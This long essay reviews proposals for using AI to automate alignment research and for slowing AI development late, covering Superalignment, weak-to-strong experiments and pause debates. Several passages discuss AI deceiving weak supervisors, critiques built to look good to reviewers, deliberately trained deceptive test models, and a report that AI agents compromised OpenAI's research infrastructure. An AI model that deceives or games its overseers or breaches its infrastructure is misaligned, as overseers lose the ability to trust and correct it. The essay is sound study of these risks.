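Leike agreed that people would eventually find it very difficult to tell whether an AI system's proposals were good or only looked good. He distinguished two claims. The strong claim is that people, without help, would never accept a bad proposal. It would be fine if they rejected some good ones, since the AI system could always produce more. If this claim were true, ordinary training on human ratings should be enough for the alignment MVP. Leike thought it was unlikely, but he wasn't certain it was false for the first AI systems that could do useful alignment research.

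The weaker claim is that people with AI assistance are better at judging alignment proposals than at producing them. Leike was generally optimistic about this claim. An AI reviewer might find flaws that an unassisted person would miss, much as the better reviewer in the example checks two more choices.

In August 2022 Leike and two colleagues made the idea part of OpenAI's published strategy. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) called alignment research "substantially easier" to evaluate than to produce, and predicted that human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing the work of AI systems. It offered some evidence from a summarisation task, in which OpenAI had trained a model to write critical comments on its own answers. People found 50% more flaws on average with these comments, which still helped when OpenAI asked people to write summaries that were wrong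 but looked plausible.

That is evidence that AI assistance can expose deliberate deception, at least by human writers. It is weaker evidence about alignment research, because a reader can check a summary against the original text but has no such text for checking an argument about how a future AI system will behave. The 50% figure also doesn't show how many flaws people still missed. OpenAI warned that AI assistance might amplify subtle biases or weaknesses in the assistant.

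Leike also argued that if people can't judge alignment proposals, good proposals from human researchers won't help much either, because nobody will be able to convince others to adopt them. One commenter replied that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but are unlikely to have been selected for looking safe when they aren't.

Another commenter feared that people would be too easy to convince, the opposite of Leike's worry. The commenter gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard, and guessed that designing it took a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning how to judge ciphers by the attacks they must resist. Even so, there was still no proof that AES was secure.

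Alternatively, one commenter suggested training an AI system to imitate existing alignment research rather than rewarding it for a reviewer's approval. This training would be less likely to teach the system to fool people, and the commenter thought imitation alone could still speed up the research substantially.

### Would AI be useful before it was dangerous?

Even research that people can judge perfectly is no use if the AI system that produces it is too dangerous to run. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that developers must choose between AI that is safe and AI that is useful enough to matter.

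Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer could build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others would be able to do the same. He argued that a weak AI is safe because it can't do much, which also means it can't stop the other developers, and that any AI able to stop them would have abilities that made it lethal if it were misaligned. He concluded that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning actions that end the period of danger but need only an AI too weak to be a threat.

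He also denied that people could make a powerful AI safe by checking its plans first. He argued that an AI that can save the world must know things people don't, so they couldn't foresee all the effects of its plans. An AI whose plans they could fully understand would be much weaker than people in that area.

Most of this concerns pivotal acts rather than alignment research directly. In the discussion of Leike's post, Christiano attributed a more general view to Yudkowsky, that any AI smart enough to help with alignment would be so smart that it would inevitably be trying to kill people. Christiano had never found this compelling and didn't think Yudkowsky had really explained it. He suspected it came from a belief that AI would begin to improve itself explosively before it became good at other kinds of research.

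Two weeks after Yudkowsky's list appeared, Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expected AI to improve itself the way people improve it, by doing research, and to get better at this gradually. He thought AI systems would soon be able to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes, at first only in small ways. They would do this well before they could double the pace of AI research, and by the time they could double it, he thought they could also greatly accelerate alignment research.

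He also rejected the search for a single act that would save the world. He thought aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in several ways, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI was a threat, and taking up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow. He also thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong about how hard it is to check research, since in almost every field verifying research is much easier than producing it.

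In the discussion of Leike's post, Christiano put the chance that self-improvement would become critical before AI made progress on alignment at roughly 50-50. He granted that useful AI doesn't make the problem go away, because if people can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AI systems would. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that there might not be much time between weak AI and very strong AI. He thought AI's share of intellectual work could easily grow from a tiny minority to a large majority within a few years.

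OpenAI listed among the limitations of its plan Yudkowsky's worry that the least capable models that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous without proper alignment, in which case "we won't get much help from our own systems". It hoped to avoid this with "narrower" systems that matched people only in the relevant fields, and it pointed out that language models didn't pursue their own goals without further training. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, a later essay on the same plan, is more doubtful about how narrow such a system could be. It treats a human-level alignment researcher as a form of AGI with similar risks, so the plan succeeds only if this AGI is easier to align than others.

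Later events have favoured Christiano on whether AI can help at all with alignment before it becomes lethal. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working on ten alignment failures in small language models, including sycophancy and deception. But researchers could measure these failures, so the work doesn't show whether AI can safely solve the problems Yudkowsky considered decisive, or whether people could judge its solutions.

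### Why a slowdown became part of the plan

The drawback Leike conceded becomes a reason to slow down if AI speeds up both alignment and capabilities research and alignment has further to go. Suppose alignment still needs 36 months of work at the pace of human researchers. A company builds an AI system that does this work four times as fast, but the system also speeds up capabilities research so much that a dangerous successor is only four months away. In those four months the system does 16 months' worth of alignment research, leaving 20 months' worth. If the company then stops capabilities research for five months, the system can finish.

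The same five-month pause would have helped less before the company had the AI system. Its human researchers would have done only five months' worth of work, leaving 15 months' worth unfinished when the dangerous successor arrived. These figures are again invented, and they are based on the assumption that the system can speed up all of the work equally, which Christiano's serial dependencies would prevent.

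*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* offers two other options. Developers could try to build an AI system that is better at alignment research than at capabilities research, or they could build one that is better at capabilities research but use it only for alignment. The second option is close to a slowdown in practice, because a company that kept such a system off capabilities work would develop AI much more slowly than it could.

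In late 2022 a critic of OpenAI's plan asked whether the company could do anything of the kind. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan but had praised OpenAI for publishing it. In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, which a colleague wrote up for them, they called on Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too and invited readers to criticise OpenAI's.

One reader pictured OpenAI's capabilities team building the next model while its alignment team used the current one for research. The reader thought this would be safe only if the company could hold back the next model until the alignment work was ready, or if the current model wouldn't cause a catastrophe before then. The reader saw no evidence that OpenAI could hold back, and asked what procedures would allow it to. Given the company's record, the reader also didn't believe it would restrict its AI assistants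 to alignment research.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether AI could help with alignment research before it became dangerous, and both positions offer another argument for a slowdown. If Yudkowsky was right, developers who wait for AI that can do alignment research will have waited too long, so they need to stop earlier. If Christiano was right, there is a period when AI is useful but not yet dangerous. That period may be short, and a slowdown would lengthen it.

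A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes AI progress as gradual and predictable until systems can do research by themselves, after which they jump to superintelligence unless someone intervenes. The difficulty for developers is then to stop at a system that can do research autonomously but isn't yet much more competent than people. A company that waited until it had such a system to discuss whether to stop might use up much of the time available.

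## 2023 to 2025: OpenAI's Superalignment programme and what it said about slowing down

On 5 July 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, announced a new team called Superalignment to carry out the proposal Leike had made the year before (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). They gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

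Leike and Sutskever wrote that existing alignment methods depend on people supervising AI, and that people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team would therefore build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it with vast amounts of computing power, and align more capable systems step by step. The work of aligning this first researcher had three parts:

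1. **A scalable training method.** AI systems would help people evaluate work that is too hard for people to judge alone, which researchers call scalable oversight. The team would also study generalisation, meaning how a model behaves on tasks that nobody can supervise after it has learned from tasks that people can.
2. **Validation.** The team would automate the search for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings.
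3. **Stress-testing.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment.

Leike explained the plan that month in a podcast interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He divided alignment research into ordinary machine learning work, such as running experiments, and the harder work of deciding what to study. As in 2022, he expected the AI industry to automate the ordinary work anyway, so his team would concentrate on the rest. He wanted AI to do 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks. If people still have to do 1% of the work, AI can increase a team's output at most about 100-fold, because the human work becomes the bottleneck.

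The automated researcher could be fairly inefficient. Leike pointed out that, unlike the competitive AI Christiano had wanted, an alignment researcher used inside OpenAI would only have to compete with hiring more people. The team could give it small, separate tasks and train it on whether each step looked good to a person, even if training it on the final results of long projects would make it more capable.

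Leike also outlined how people could check research without an answer key. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a piece of work, such as a bug in some code, and train a model to tell the flawed version from the original. They then ask the same kind of model to write critiques and count how often it mentions the flaw. If the model can pick out the flawed version 90% of the time but mentions the flaw in only 60% of its critiques, it is failing to report problems it can detect. Filan worried that each round of training might produce critiques that only sounded good to people. Leike called this a valid concern and proposed measuring it by training a deceptive model and seeing whether the oversight methods flagged it.

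Such a model would need a harmless goal. It might try to get a person to say a catchphrase, or to run a computer command that does nothing, while hiding the attempt. Leike compared this to hiring someone to test a building's security by getting inside and shaking your hand.

### What OpenAI said about pace

Leike and Sutskever's announcement contains nothing about slowing AI development. The closest it comes is a footnote in which they hoped the findings would let OpenAI and the wider community "plan appropriately" if the company lacked very high confidence in its solutions.

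In the interview, Leike thought it reasonably likely that AI would improve very quickly once it could contribute to its own development. He wanted automated alignment researchers to keep up by doing the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week, and didn't propose slowing the improvement down. He expected some delay anyway, because training a large new model usually takes a few months, and OpenAI could use the current one for alignment research in the meantime.

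Leike gave another reason to expect alignment to keep up: far fewer people worked on it than on capabilities. If 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities, and AI adds the equivalent of 1,000 researchers to each, the labour going into alignment grows elevenfold while the labour going into capabilities only doubles. But a company chooses how many copies of its AI work on each, so the argument depends on alignment getting an equal share. This made OpenAI's promise of computing power for alignment central to the plan.

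The four-year deadline was mid-2027. Leike wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align the automated researcher, and to have mostly finished building it by mid-2026, leaving a year to use it to align superintelligence. If AI progress was slower than expected, the project could take longer without much harm. Filan asked about the harder case, in which AI was capable enough by the deadline but the alignment techniques weren't ready. Leike said that OpenAI would have to tell the public it had failed, and that what came next would depend on the state of the world. He would then ask, among other questions, "Can we get ourselves more time somehow", but he had no procedure for getting it.

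Leike worried most about a model that was probably aligned but that left a few experts unsure. In his example, releasing the model would earn a billion dollars a week, and commercial pressure would grow as the company delayed week after week while the experts' tests remained inconclusive. His remedy was to get much better at measuring alignment. Filan added that delay might also harm safety if the company could have been using the model for alignment research, and Leike agreed. A late slowdown avoids that harm only if the company keeps running the model internally while it holds back the release and the training of a successor.

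OpenAI had discussed slowing down twice earlier in 2023. In February, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* said an AGI able to speed up its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly. OpenAI thought a slower transition would be easier to make safe, and that coordination among developers "to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important". It added that society might need the time to adapt even if alignment didn't require it. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI wrote that it planned eventually to use AI to come up with new alignment techniques, but it didn't suggest slowing down to give AI time to do this.

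In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever considered an international agreement to limit how much the most advanced AI could improve each year. They called safety an open research question but did not mention that AI might do the research. They also thought stopping superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult, since it would take something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail.

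| Text | AI doing alignment research | Slowing down | Does it tie them together? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Planning for AGI and beyond*, February 2023 | A longer-term aim | Developers coordinate at critical junctures | No |
| *Governance of superintelligence*, May 2023 | Absent | A possible yearly limit on capability growth | No |
| *Introducing Superalignment*, July 2023 | The main goal | Absent | No |
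| Leike's interview with Filan, July 2023 | The main goal | Raised briefly, as a response to a missed deadline | No |

OpenAI published both halves of the late-slowdown plan within five months but never combined them. The February post comes closest, because AI that can accelerate its own development could probably help with alignment too. But OpenAI didn't say what level of capability would count as a critical juncture, or what it would do if other developers refused to coordinate.

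Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the February post to a hypothetical ExxonMobil statement promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison applies to any plan to be careful later, because outsiders can't test the promise until they need it to be kept.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), in December 2023. The researchers tested whether a weak supervisor can get a much stronger model to use its full abilities. People can't yet practise supervising a superhuman model, so the researchers used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

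They trained the small model on a task with correct answers, then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They trained the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they trained the large model separately on correct answers to find out how well it could do. The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (best score − supervisor's score)

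Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, and the large model gets 90% when trained on correct answers. If the large model gets 75% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered 15 points of the 30-point gap, a PGR of 50%. If it only copied the small model, mistakes included, it would get 60%, a PGR of zero.

There is good reason to hope for more than that, because a large model has already learned a great deal about the subject from its original training text. The labels only have to show it which task to do.

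| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | About half, with a GPT-2-level model supervising GPT-4 | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised it to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the models were closer in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
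| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers added roughly 10 to 20 points |

Student models did better than their supervisors in almost every case. OpenAI's summary for a wider audience, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), reported that GPT-4 supervised in this way typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the language tasks. OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants for work on aligning superhuman AI.

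The poor result on chatbot preferences matters most for the Superalignment plan, because it means weak supervision worked worst on the task closest to how companies align AI. Developers use reward models, which predict people's preferences, to train assistants to behave as people want. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

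They also tested the idea of aligning AI in small steps, on which both iterated amplification and Superalignment depend. A small model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised a larger one, and so on up to the largest. This clearly helped in chess, where plain training did badly when the supervisor was much smaller than the model it supervised. It made only a small difference on the language tasks in early tests, and none on chatbot preferences. A chain of small steps doesn't help much if each step loses about as much as a single large one would.

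When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to learn its supervisor's mistakes. Rewarding the student for confidence reduced this problem on the language tasks. Surprisingly, larger students copied the mistakes less than smaller ones did.

Burns and colleagues warned that this might not carry over to superintelligence. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may copy human mistakes much more easily than GPT-4 copied those of a small model. GPT-4's training data also probably included human discussions of many of the test questions, whereas no training text contains people demonstrating superhuman abilities. To test this second worry, the researchers used an older image-recognition system to supervise a stronger vision model that had been trained without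 image labels. The stronger model still did much better than its supervisor, which is encouraging, although recognising images is not a superhuman skill.

The experiment also did not test for dishonesty. The small supervisor model was less capable than the large student model, but the student had no incentive to mislead it, whereas a scheming AI doing alignment research would have one.

Later researchers found theoretical as well as experimental limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces them mainly to the quality of the weak model and to strong models that fit its labels too closely. In the mathematical framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), brief training on weak labels isn't guaranteed to reach the right answer even with unlimited data.

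Some newer methods make the strong model rely less on its weak supervisor. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model decides which questions it needs weak labels for. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning when to trust the weak supervisor, and describes the results as nearly lossless. These methods may be very useful for getting good answers out of an honest model. But they give more weight to what the strong model already believes, which makes them a poor safeguard when people want to check whether it is honest. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) measures a related danger, cases in which the strong model is confidently wrong while the weak one is unsure. A weak supervisor would struggle to catch those errors even when the strong model isn't trying to deceive it.

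### The end of the team

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams, a change that had begun weeks earlier.

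Leike gave his reasons publicly, writing that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and that they had "finally reached a breaking point", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, sometimes struggling to get computing power for its research.

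Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work said it never received anything close to its promised share of computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share was around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

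The promise was also vague. Leike had told Filan that it covered a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI had or had ordered. But one of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how the company would spread this over the four years. It could have meant 20% or 5% every year, or almost nothing until the last year.

Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Altman, who returned as chief executive within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. On either account, the company's largest public commitment to alignment was poorly protected from its other priorities.

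OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power when it expected superintelligence to be years away, and it could have kept developing new models with the rest. A late slowdown would require a much larger sacrifice, probably when AI was most valuable and rivals were closest behind. The Superalignment case doesn't prove that a company would refuse to slow down, but it is a reason why any commitment to do so should have an exact trigger, an agreed measure and someone outside the company to enforce it.

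Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasised rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, which Kahn read as a shift from theoretical work on future models towards checking models in development. By August, several people who had worked on the weak-to-strong experiment had also left, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu (Fortune, 2024).

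### From an alignment researcher to an AI researcher

OpenAI returned to automated research in October 2025, with a broader goal. In a livestream, Altman said the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern*. Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, joined him on the livestream.

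The 2023 goal had been an alignment researcher. An AI researcher can also work on alignment, but it can equally well make AI more capable, the drawback Leike had conceded in 2022. The dates had also slipped, since March 2028 is about eight months after the Superalignment team had hoped to finish aligning superintelligence, with a year's help from an automated researcher.

A week or so after the livestream, OpenAI again raised the possibility of slowing down, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). The company wrote that AI systems seemed more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%. It also wrote that safety and alignment research could help with global decisions, such as "whether the whole field should slow development" to study AI more carefully as it approached recursive self-improvement (RSI). RSI is AI improving AI, the process behind an intelligence explosion.

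The timing is close to that of a late slowdown, and OpenAI's purpose was to leave more time for safety research. But OpenAI presented the slowdown as a decision for the whole field and made no commitment of its own. It didn't suggest that AI would do the research during the delay. Its firmest statement was that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". This rule covers only deployment, so a company could follow it and still train such a system at full speed.

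OpenAI met the first of its two targets. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of their own. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

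OpenAI kept March 2028 as its date for the full researcher and noted that such a system could also do alignment research. It promised to slow or stop development if it found that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. It had already done this on a small scale in July. After discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

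New security restrictions in August cut the computing power used for training and experiments on Astra, OpenAI's most advanced class of models, by a further 59.2% in a week, but researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models. Restricting Astra therefore did little to reduce the total amount of this work. A late slowdown is meant to free computing power for alignment, so it would need to control how that computing power is used.

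*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) combined automated alignment research with slowing down, more than three years after OpenAI had first published the two ideas separately. It described two ways to respond to AI that increasingly drives its own development. Developers could strengthen alignment and monitoring as AI improved, or they could coordinate to slow down until they had more confidence in those measures. Pachocki favoured doing both, with automated research focused on finding new alignment methods. He thought no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. He left those standards to be worked out, and didn't tie the start of a slowdown to AI reaching expert level at alignment research.

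## 2022 to 2026: Arguments for pausing late and spending a lead on alignment

Several researchers outside OpenAI proposed combining automated alignment research with a slowdown years before Pachocki did. They mainly argued that a limited delay produces more alignment research if developers save it until AI can do the work. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, Clymer gave the example of AI assistance that makes progress ten times as fast for eight months, which would amount to about six years of research.

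The argument for pausing late works only if the total amount of delay is roughly fixed. It is fixed for a company that can pause only until its rivals catch up. Politics may fix it too. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and become less willing to pause later, when it would help. If early pauses instead make later ones easier, as Carlsmith thinks they might, developers don't have to choose between pausing early and pausing late.

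An early pause can also leave less time for research later. If developers stop training larger models for six months while chips and algorithms keep improving, progress is faster afterwards and partly catches up. One writer guessed that such a pause would add six months at the current level of AI and remove about three at a more capable level. On that guess, the pause is worthwhile only if a month of research now is worth more than half a month of research later. If AI makes later research ten times as fast, a month now is worth only a tenth as much as a month later.

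### Finnveden's model

In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity, estimated how much research a lead could make possible. He imagined a "cautious coalition" some number of months ahead of everyone else. It keeps its lead as long as it leaks no technology and moves as fast as its rivals will when they reach the same level. The second condition is demanding because the coalition has to use AI to speed up its own research if its rivals will later do the same.

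The coalition stops improving capabilities when further progress would bring a significant risk of AI takeover, and it puts all its effort into alignment until its rivals catch up. Finnveden expected a real coalition to become careful more gradually, but an abrupt stop made the calculations easier.

He measured AI labour in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. He supposed that the coalition had trained its model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023, and he made three further assumptions:

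1. The same chips can run enough copies of the model to produce about 20 million tokens a second, or 23 million in the more exact figure in his notes.
2. Every 100 tokens produce as much alignment progress as one second of a human researcher's work.
3. Each copy produces 50 tokens a second, and ten copies working in parallel replace one researcher.

Ten copies produce 500 tokens a second, so they do five seconds' worth of human research every second. They also work 24 hours a day, three times as long as a person with an eight-hour day. Each team of ten therefore does 15 months of research in one month. Dividing 23 million tokens by 500 gives 46,000 teams.

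Finnveden's published answer was 15,000 researchers working for 15 months, which is about a third of the number of researchers his inputs imply. He seems to have accounted for the eight-hour workday when calculating the speed but not the total. The copies do as much research as 230,000 people working around the clock, and he divided that number by 15. But it would take 690,000 people working eight hours a day to do the same amount of research, and dividing that by 15 gives 46,000.

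The correction favours the plan, but it matters much less than the second assumption, the figure of 100 tokens, which Finnveden said he had "more-or-less made up". If the true figure is 1,000, the total falls by a factor of ten, and the effect on speed depends on how the copies divide the work.

| Assumptions | Number of researchers replaced | Months of research each does in a month | Total researcher-months |
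| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finnveden's published answer | 15,000 | 15 | 225,000 |
| His inputs, with the arithmetic corrected | 46,000 | 15 | 690,000 |
| 1,000 tokens, with ten copies per researcher | 46,000 | 1.5 | 69,000 |
| 1,000 tokens, with 100 copies per researcher | 4,600 | 15 | 69,000 |

With ten copies per researcher and the higher token requirement, the workforce would be huge but hardly faster than people. It could try many ideas at once but would make slow progress on problems that must be solved in sequence, which was one of Christiano's worries about delegation. All four estimates also assume that every training chip runs the AI researchers, leaving none for their experiments.

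The need for human supervision could reduce the benefit further. Finnveden warned that if alignment methods depend on human supervisors, the supervisors' small number and slow thinking could dramatically limit what the AI systems achieve. For example, if people needed one hour to check every 40 hours' worth of AI research, the amount of research in the corrected estimate would require about 17,000 full-time supervisors able to judge alignment research.

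If someone stole the coalition's model, the coalition would lose its whole lead at once, and its main effect on the world would have been to help less careful developers build superintelligence sooner. The coalition may also need to sell access to the model to pay for training, and selling access is likely to leak information about how the model was built.

Finnveden also distinguished between the amount of work AI can do safely and the smaller amount people can be confident it is doing safely, which depends on how much alignment research they have done beforehand. He thought AI might rescue an otherwise hopeless situation, but said it would be very scary to need this on a short deadline. He thought a collective slowdown would be much safer, because more people could watch the AIs doing the research and there would be time to stop if something looked wrong.

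The plan relaxes Christiano's requirement that safe AI be competitive. Finnveden pointed out that a developer with a temporary lead can use slow, expensive methods, such as having people check large amounts of output, to find better ones. The methods also don't need to work for superintelligence, as long as they work well enough to help align the next system. He thought people's eventual understanding of alignment might depend less on early research than on developers' willingness to slow down near the end.

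### Plans for a company in the lead

Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, had described a similar situation in *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (2022). In his scenario, a fictional company, Magma, believes that within a year it can build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world radically. It has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable.

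If Magma deploys its AI, the AI may turn out to be misaligned, but if it holds back, a less careful developer may deploy one instead. So Magma uses its time to make its systems safer and harder to steal, and to seek agreements with other companies, including mergers. An international agency monitors everyone's projects and shuts down dangerous ones if it has the authority.

In Karnofsky's scenario, once Magma has a powerful system it has good reason to trust, it uses that system to align stronger ones and to develop safety methods it can share. It also keeps improving its capabilities, so that careful developers stay ahead of careless ones. The scenario differs from a late slowdown because most of the waiting comes before Magma trusts its first powerful system, and AI contributes most to alignment afterwards, when Magma is trying to stay ahead.

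In Karnofsky's scenario, if this failed and other developers seemed certain to deploy dangerous AI, Magma and the agency might urge governments to gain time by suppressing AI development worldwide, using cyberattacks or a credible threat of military intervention if necessary. One reader of the scenario was less sure that companies had to race, arguing that if every leading company cared about safety, the remaining pressure might be mostly psychological and small incentives could overcome it.

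Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, covered the technical side of the same scenario. He drew heavily on conversations with Christiano, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman, who also gave Finnveden comments and ideas. The early versions of the plan therefore came from a small group who knew one another's thinking, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

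Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, brought similar ideas to a wider audience in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter on superalignment, he argues that training on human feedback won't work for superhuman systems, proposes ways to align models somewhat smarter than people, and then turns to automating alignment research. He expected plenty of AI labour for this work. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, he thought a few more years of growth in computing power would be enough to run as many as 100 million AI systems equivalent to human researchers.

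In the next chapter, on competition with China, Aschenbrenner argues that safety depends on a healthy lead. Finnveden's lead could belong to any careful group, but Aschenbrenner was thinking mainly of a country. In a 2024 summary for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, he wrote that he expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Who holds the lead affects how long anyone can pause. If the United States is a year ahead of China but its two best companies are a month apart, neither company can pause for a year unless the government stops the other or brings them together.

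Clymer's January 2025 plan is also for a company called Magma, but here Magma is within a few months of the most advanced developers. He thought it was probably a good strategy to slow down significantly at some point after AI had tripled the speed of AI software research. By then, the systems would be more dangerous and rivals would be more worried. Magma would also gain less from making its systems more capable, because its safety methods would limit how much reliable work it could get from them.

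His advice about what to do at that point depends on the other developers:

- If a successful coordinated pause is plausible, Magma should always choose it.
- If it isn't, and Magma is unlikely to fall decisively behind, it should continue until AI can take over AI research and safety work from people.
- If Magma is likely to fall decisively behind, it should stop competing and spend far more of its resources on safety, which Clymer called "self-destruction".

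Clymer held the last two rules weakly. Under them, Magma keeps going if nobody will join a pause, whereas Finnveden's coalition, which also has a lead, uses it to stop alone. Clymer reasoned that a leading company can continue to do relevant safety research, acquire more chips and drop out later. A company six months behind may have only a few months of influence left before a reckless leading company removes people from its research altogether, so it has less reason to delay dropping out.

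He also thought companies were unprepared to use the extra time. If they suddenly had powerful AI assistance, he expected them to waste much of it, because very few people had thought deeply about how to evaluate whether an AI system is safe. Before the threefold speed-up, he wanted Magma to work on raising awareness of the risks, getting safety research out of AI systems, and extreme security. Magma could also agree with other developers in advance on what would trigger a slowdown, though that agreement would have to hold when stopping was hardest commercially and politically.

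One commenter liked the idea of a pause but wanted it just before AI could match top experts at all AI research. Clymer's timeline allows for this, since he wrote that a coordinated pause could happen at any time. Another commenter suggested that a company leaving the race should spend everything it had left on research and lobbying, which would greatly increase safety funding.

### The 2023 debate about pausing at once

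The case for a late pause developed alongside a public argument about an immediate one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That September several writers debated the idea on the Effective Altruism Forum.

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would harm alignment research by restricting it to models no more capable than GPT-4. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and the theories they produced were, in her view, mostly useless and sometimes misleading. She expected this to happen again if researchers couldn't test their ideas on new systems.

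This objection supports a late pause over an early one because it implies that access to capable systems is more valuable. But the historical comparison is weaker than it looks, since researchers who paused in 2023 would still have had GPT-4 to study, which is far more capable than any model available in 2019. One reader replied that the failure of the older theories didn't show that the newer experimental methods would succeed, because both might fail if alignment is hard enough.

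Belrose's second argument was that a pause would create a hardware overhang, a stock of better chips that becomes available for training all at once when the pause ends. She estimated that the computing power available for a given price doubles every two and a half years, so the same money would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after 20 years. AI might then improve so suddenly that people had no time to notice and correct its faults. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from such jumps.

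But at that rate, a six-month pause would make chips only about 15% better value. The overhang is therefore a serious objection to long pauses that leave chip development alone, but a minor one to a company spending a short lead. Algorithms may be a bigger problem for a late pause, because AI systems that can do alignment research can probably also find better training methods, which would be ready to use when the pause ended. Another participant questioned the overhang, arguing that if a pause began just below AGI and stayed in force, better algorithms and more computing power at run time would bring existing models to AGI without a sudden end to the pause.

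Belrose also expected a pause to push research underground or into countries with looser rules. One critic called this a straw man, saying that serious advocates didn't want a few countries to stop for a while and then remove all limits. The critic wanted governments to monitor computing power first, then negotiate an international system that allowed only AI whose developers had shown it to be safe. Belrose replied that too few countries would join, so advocates would get either a partial pause or none.

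They then argued over precedents. The critic said that treaties had mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a world government. Another commenter could think of no powerful and profitable technology that countries had effectively banned in the past 150 years. The critic suggested two examples, human cloning and chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These cases show that bans are possible, but neither technology gave countries anything like the military and economic advantages that people expect from advanced AI.

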